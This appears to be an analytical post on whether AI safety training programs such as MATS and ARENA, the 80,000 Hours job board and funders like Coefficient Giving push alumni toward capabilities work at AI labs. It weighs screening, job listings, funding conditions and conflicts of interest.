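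Researchers also disagree about whether programs should select for concern about AI risk. One MATS mentor was "not very sold" on it as a key measure for technical researchers and cared more about whether people wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. The critic of MATS's admissions was gloomy about recruiting people who didn't seem to care deeply about the risk, at least for an organization whose mission is to reduce it. MATS said that more and more of its mentors cared mainly about how well fellows carry out research, and it considered this an advantage.

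The mentor's view is reasonable if the aim is good research, but capabilities teams also look for deep curiosity about how intelligence works. A program that selected only for curiosity would have little reason to expect its alumni to turn down an interesting job at a lab. Programs could instead ask applicants to argue for their own view of the risks and grade the reasoning, whatever the conclusion. This would take reviewers longer than comparing a list with an answer key, and considerably longer in total with more than 2,000 applicants.

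### Pledges and follow-up

Programs can only assess the plans people have when they apply. Someone can be sincere at admission and still change their mind during the program or after a few years at a lab. MATS could check again when fellows apply for the extension, after mentors have worked with them for about three months. But the extension depends on a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, and about 80% of applicants get in. The MATS analysis refers to a memo in which Chris Ackerman argues for filtering more aggressively on commitment to safety.

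The application pages of MATS, ARENA, the Astra Fellowship and BlueDot mention no pledge to stay in safety work. A pledge would be hard to enforce, and awkward to write because people disagree about which jobs count. A program could require alumni to repay their stipend if they joined a capabilities team within two years, but a lab that wanted to hire them could easily cover $19,200. An unenforceable pledge might still discourage some people from leaving safety work, but it might also put off applicants who take promises seriously without deterring those who don't.

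Programs follow up with participants to measure results, not to hold them to a plan. On the last day of its summer 2026 bootcamp, ARENA asked all 26 participants about their careers. Six had arranged full-time safety jobs before the bootcamp began, and six more were in hiring processes. Another eight were applying for alignment jobs, and five planned to. The last was heading for work that combines AI safety and biosecurity. Participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them had risen from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10.

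None of the 26 people said they planned to work on capabilities. That is encouraging, but people who had just spent five weeks in an office full of safety researchers were unlikely to tell the organizers about such a plan. Their jobs in 2028 would be much better evidence of whether ARENA can recognize who will stay in safety work.

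## What have organizers, job boards and funders done?

Screening applicants doesn't help alumni who want a safety job and can't find one. In 2026, organizers expanded programs for other kinds of safety work, such as founding and running organizations and advising governments. 80,000 Hours has limited its job board's listings at leading labs to safety, policy and security jobs, and strengthened its warnings about working at those labs. Funders seem to have changed less, and none appears to have publicly tied a grant to where a program's alumni go on to work.

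### Programs for generalists

In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, a three-month program in Berkeley for "generalists", people who manage projects, recruit staff, make grants or run organizations. They had concluded from their own hiring and about 30 conversations with senior people in the field that these jobs were the hardest to fill. A research opening often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings might attract hundreds of applicants, but often no more than five who met the core requirements.

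They partly blamed the training programs, most of which prepare people for research. In their view, research fellowships were better at turning people with open career plans into researchers than at producing researchers who would consider other work. This could make the capabilities problem worse. Someone who wants only to do research, and keeps losing out to dozens of other qualified applicants, may start looking at research jobs on capabilities teams.

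But Kairos and Constellation gave different reasons. They pointed to the unfilled jobs and to lower returns from adding researchers, especially outside the top 10%. They also thought that AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work, and that the field didn't have enough people to spend the coming funding well. The residency mainly addressed a shortage of generalists, and only indirectly the shortage of research jobs. None of these reasons concerns alumni who go into capabilities work, so the residency wasn't a response to the critics.

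*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the projects of the 27 people in the first cohort. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organized a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis set up the Longitude DC Intensive, an eight-day program in Washington for 15 technical safety professionals interested in policy. Managers at safety organizations typically get no training for the role, and Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten of them and piloted workshops for them. Training managers could also help with the shortage of research jobs, because organizations without enough supervisors can't hire many juniors.

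At least two projects continued past the summer. In November, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) listed the Longitude intensive and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

These projects probably keep few people out of capabilities work. The Longitude participants already work in safety, and few of the lawyers and managers at a career workshop would otherwise have joined a pretraining team. The residency is also tiny, with about one resident for every 80 research fellows expected in 2026.

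Generalists can work for labs too, where a good recruiter or program manager helps a capabilities team move faster. Labs are also hiring more people to sell their products. Kairos and Constellation hope that most job-seeking residents will find full-time work at an "impactful" organization within a year of finishing. By late summer 2027 they should be able to report how many did, and how many of them joined labs.

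### New organizations

New safety organizations create jobs that alumni can take. Constellation's incubator hosts three to six founding teams for six months. It has no curriculum but includes a review around the fourth month. MATS has a founder track and also offers a stream with the investors at Halcyon Futures for fellows who want to develop products or build organizations. One of the stream's mentors invests in areas such as cyber defense and the control of advanced AI, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*.

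If six teams each hired ten people, one incubator cohort would create 60 jobs. That would help, but the field trains more than 2,000 research fellows a year.

Organizers also look for founders among people who don't already care about safety. Sean Ahrens, a Generator resident who helped the Constellation incubator and the MATS founder track, looked for candidates at events for startup founders and techno-optimists. He was willing to advise people whose projects clearly had nothing to do with AI safety, hoping to interest them in the field.

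This could be one of the best ways to reduce capabilities work, because some of these people would have started AI companies anyway. It could also give commercially minded founders useful contacts and a reputation for caring about safety. MATS was already worried about such founders in 2023.

### What programs publish about alumni

Programs still mostly publish the share of their alumni who work in safety, and MATS's 8:1 ratio appeared in a forum comment.

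Bryan Sukidi has been building Talent Commons, a Generator project intended for recruitment. It is a shared directory to which programs contribute data on applicants and participants who consent. MATS, Constellation and Kairos are working with him on an early pilot. If the directory also recorded people's later jobs, organizers could compare the careers of accepted and rejected applicants across several programs. But people who join a capabilities team would have little reason to update their profiles, so someone would still have to look up their jobs.

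Kairos has also tried to write decision emails that prompt people whose strengths may lie elsewhere to consider other options, without discouraging those who read too much into a rejection.

Organizers haven't shrunk their programs in response to the criticism. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, reported in 2026 that it had doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six.

### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

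Remmelt Ellen, who opposes safety research at labs, emailed 80,000 Hours in 2023 about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs that its board listed under AI safety. Ellen published the email the following February in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. Ellen argued in the email that OpenAI had drawn Google and others into a race, that Anthropic seemed to be doing the same, and that the board didn't warn applicants about either company's record. Ellen also objected that some of the jobs looked more like political lobbying or engineering support than safety work.

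According to Ellen, 80,000 Hours staff removed one listing after the email and another after the post. The organization kept the rest because it thought a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers.

In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, and the public learned that it had pressured departing employees not to criticize it. 80,000 Hours then stopped listing OpenAI jobs that were only loosely related to safety. In July, the LessWrong writer Raemon called for 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI jobs.

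Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI if they had a clear plan and could keep their own judgment under pressure. But Raemon thought this took rare skill, and that a job board sends people there without checking whether they have it. Raemon would have removed Anthropic from the board too, though that case seemed less clear, but did not object to articles that helped readers think through taking a job at a lab.

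The board's manager replied that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the company. The board now posted only information security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI. The manager argued that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world would be better off if it succeeded. The manager had lost confidence that OpenAI would make existential safety a priority, but didn't expect its descriptions of its safety teams to be outright lies. If a team published research that didn't match its description, the manager would reconsider.

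Much of the argument that followed was about how far to trust those descriptions. Raemon was about 55% confident that a job OpenAI advertised as "safety" had much to do with existential safety, and 25% confident that it would do more good than harm. Another commenter thought 55% was too low for alignment research jobs, because people who took them had rarely been moved to other work against their will. Others expected subtler pressure, such as a manager repeatedly asking for safety work that also improved a product.

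Raemon's 25% figure isn't enough to decide whether to list the jobs. Even if the other 75% are harmful, listing them all would do more good than harm if each good job helped more than three times as much as each bad one hurt.

One critic made a better objection, arguing that a listing would mostly influence undecided people, because anyone qualified for an alignment job at OpenAI had already heard of the company. Undecided people might apply because they trusted 80,000 Hours, and they were less likely to have the firm plan that Raemon considered necessary. The critic made an exception for security specialists, who might not have thought of applying.

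People also use job boards to find openings at companies they already know, so a listing could still help a well-prepared person apply in time. But the objection makes the case for listing security jobs stronger than that for listing alignment jobs.

Some readers proposed keeping the jobs but putting those that needed careful thought in a separate section. One organizer of local AI safety groups considered boycotting 80,000 Hours until its job board carried warnings. Another commenter compared the board to a rating agency, arguing that an agency that can't give bad ratings fails at its main task. The commenter also recalled the harm done when people trusted the effective altruism community's view of FTX.

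About a month after Raemon's post, 80,000 Hours changed its description of OpenAI to say that it "posted" certain jobs there rather than "recommended" them, and to mention concerns about how OpenAI treated its staff. For all three leading labs, it now pointed readers to "concerns about doing harm" instead of "considerations".

### What the board lists now

Complaints continued, with one reader reporting in a comment under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, an announcement of a new YouTube channel, that they had seen dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, not all of them in safety. The 80,000 Hours job board's pages *Google DeepMind*, *OpenAI* and *Anthropic* have since shown only safety, policy and security jobs. The table draws on these pages as they stood on different dates.

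| Lab | Date | Jobs listed | Advice from 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | October 2025 | 12 | The listed jobs may be high-impact; it doesn't necessarily recommend others |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 30 | It recommends almost no jobs there because of the company's safety record, but safety and security work could be extremely important |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | 38 | Take a safety job only with a confident case for its impact, compared with your other options, that you have discussed with others |

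Alongside its advice on Anthropic, 80,000 Hours warns that the frontier companies are "gambling with our future" by racing toward AI that improves itself. It also asks readers to consider whether a job there is their best opportunity.

The critics therefore got most of what they wanted on warnings and non-safety jobs, but 80,000 Hours didn't remove any of the three companies. Although the warnings have become much stronger, the number of Anthropic jobs on the board has risen slightly, from the 33 Ellen counted in July 2024 to 38. Anthropic has grown a lot since then, so those jobs are probably a smaller share of its openings. The board also still lists policy jobs at labs, although 80,000 Hours writes on the same pages that it is confident in recommending only safety and security work. Ellen's objection to lobbying jobs may still apply to some of them.

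The board has meanwhile become more focused on AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), its manager announced that it would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because transformative AI could plausibly arrive within five years. This may not redirect many people, since about 88% of the board's users already clicked only or mostly on jobs related to transformative AI.

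The board still posts junior jobs in those other fields, partly because they teach skills that people could later use to work on AI. 80,000 Hours once used a similar argument for listing non-safety jobs at labs, and it still describes labs as among the best places to gain career capital. It doesn't explain why that reason is enough for a junior job at an animal charity but not for one at OpenAI, though the obvious answer is that the charity job won't speed up AI.

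People can also find OpenAI jobs on other boards without seeing 80,000 Hours' doubts about working there. Most listings on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* come from 80,000 Hours and another career service, Probably Good. In August 2026 the board carried an OpenAI research job on the safety of self-improving AI, labeled "direct high impact on an important cause".

80,000 Hours now also addresses people who already work at labs. In *What should you do next?*, it tells them that they have rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear, and offers advice on using it. Its examples include Jade Leung, who left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left and founded the AI Futures Project. It also mentions current employees who raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities and got commitments from the company.

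These examples show that people can leave a lab and do influential safety work. But 80,000 Hours chose them because they succeeded, so they don't show how often this happens. It also doesn't seem to have published how many people took lab jobs because of its job board, or what they would have done otherwise. Without that data, neither side can show how much good or harm the listings did.

### Coefficient Giving's position

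Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team funds many of the organizations in this dispute, including MATS, BlueDot, Constellation and 80,000 Hours. Its 11 staff make up a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity. The team gave away at least $150 million in 2025, but training programs received only part of that because it also funded conferences, university groups and journalism.

In her March 2026 post, Asya Bergal acknowledged that capacity-building can do harm but expected most efforts by thoughtful, well-informed people to be very positive. In the comments, she said she thought that for most programs, the number of people added to work on catastrophic risks would look "extremely favorable" compared with any speedup of AI.

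She didn't give a number. She based her view on an overall judgment of what groups concerned with global catastrophes had achieved over the years, even after counting serious failures such as the conduct of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. She had heard arguments that the overall effect was negative, or that some large classes of work had been especially harmful, but mostly left them out because they weren't the subject of her post. She invited people who thought these arguments were important to talk to her in person.

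Bergal knows these grants far better than most critics do, so her opinion is some evidence. But outsiders can't check it, and the team's survey of career influences can't confirm it because the survey selected people for doing useful work.

She also wanted some people to leave their current jobs. She thought many recent hires at large technical and policy organizations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could do more good by founding or helping to lead a capacity-building organization. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, agreed that anyone who could do this should strongly consider it, but he didn't know how many people could.

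That would take some people out of labs and create more programs, which would multiply whatever effect training has on both safety and capabilities.

One reader proposed that Coefficient Giving offer insurance to people who leave a job to try this work. Those who failed and couldn't find another decent job would get $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years, or a maximum of $120,000 to $300,000 each, though the reader expected few to need the money for long. A similar promise to program alumni might keep some from taking a capabilities job when their savings ran out. It would also pay many people who would never have taken a capabilities job, and the funder would have to decide who had tried hard enough to find safety work.

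### Habryka's test

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggested in reply to another commenter that good capacity-building can be told from bad by the incentives people will face afterwards. He said a bad program mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for becoming more powerful themselves. A good one puts them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, with some regard for accuracy. He called this his best short version, not a complete rule, and expected exceptions within each group.

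Bergal weighs the people a program adds to the field against the speedup it causes. A funder can apply Habryka's test without knowing either, so it can be used before a program has any alumni. Safety jobs at labs are also suspect under this test, because safety staff work under the same commercial incentives as their colleagues. A program that sent all its graduates to METR would probably pass and one that sent them all to Anthropic's alignment team would probably fail, even though the two would look identical in a simple count of safety placements.

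The test's results are less clear for the newer programs. The Longitude intensive teaches technical people how government works, but a political career also rewards people for gaining power. Founders get control over money and staff. One Generator resident helped organize a weekend for 40 top competitive debaters, with speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The weekend might have helped the debaters understand the risks, but the organizers also hoped to win them over to AI safety.

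Neither Habryka nor Bergal is a neutral judge, since Habryka's LessWrong exists to help people make sense of AI and Bergal is defending her own team's grants. Incentives also don't determine what everyone does. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic's pretraining work and publicly warned about extinction. The test is therefore better for deciding which programs need a closer look than which ones to stop funding.

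### Other funders and conditions on grants

Three other funders support AI safety work on a smaller scale. The Long-Term Future Fund often pays individuals, and one of its grants let Marius Hobbhahn start safety research before he joined MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor. Manifund lets donors choose among projects posted on its website.

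None of the three appears to have a public policy on training programs whose alumni go into capabilities work. Funders could be setting conditions privately. Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact several times without publishing the results.

A strict limit could backfire. If a funder threatened to end its support when more than 10% of a program's alumni were in capabilities work, a program near the limit could describe a borderline job as safety research, or stop looking for alumni who didn't answer its survey. If it had traced 100 people, the classification of one job could decide whether it kept its funding. Programs that counted honestly could therefore be more likely to lose their grants than careless ones.

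Funders could require programs to publish how many alumni were in safety, product, capabilities and other work after two and five years, and how many they couldn't find, without punishing programs for the results. If looking up each person took one hour at $100, checking 2,000 fellows once would cost $200,000, or about 0.13% of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

### Ties between funders, programs and labs

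Critics also doubt that the people making these decisions are independent of the labs. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. People also move between Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. Carlsmith left the funder for Anthropic in November 2025. He spoke only for himself in announcing the move, but disclosed that he had shown the announcement to communications staff at both organizations before publishing it.

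These ties could make 80,000 Hours reluctant to criticize Anthropic, but its recent warning is fairly harsh. A critic could still see favoritism, because the warning criticizes "the frontier companies" as a group, while 80,000 Hours' advice on OpenAI was about that company's own record. But OpenAI had given 80,000 Hours more specific reasons for distrust, including its broken promise to the superalignment team and its treatment of departing employees. The two warnings were also eight months apart, so the difference may only reflect a change in the organization's views.

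The financial ties will probably get stronger, because many people in the field expect Anthropic employees to become major donors. If 75 early employees each gave half of $1 million in shares to charity, their donations plus the company's matching contributions could equal what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

One reader of Bergal's post considered this a reason to train more people now, because programs take time to set up and, once money is plentiful, the field will mainly lack good people and projects to spend it on. This is reasonable, but it means wealth from building advanced AI could pay for the programs that labs hire from.

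Donors could influence a program without asking for anything in return. Its staff would know that publishing a high number of capabilities placements at Anthropic, or advising alumni not to work there, could offend the people who fund their salaries. Having more donors normally makes a program less dependent on any one of them, but it would do less to make the program independent of Anthropic if the old funder had a family tie to the company's president and the new donors worked there.
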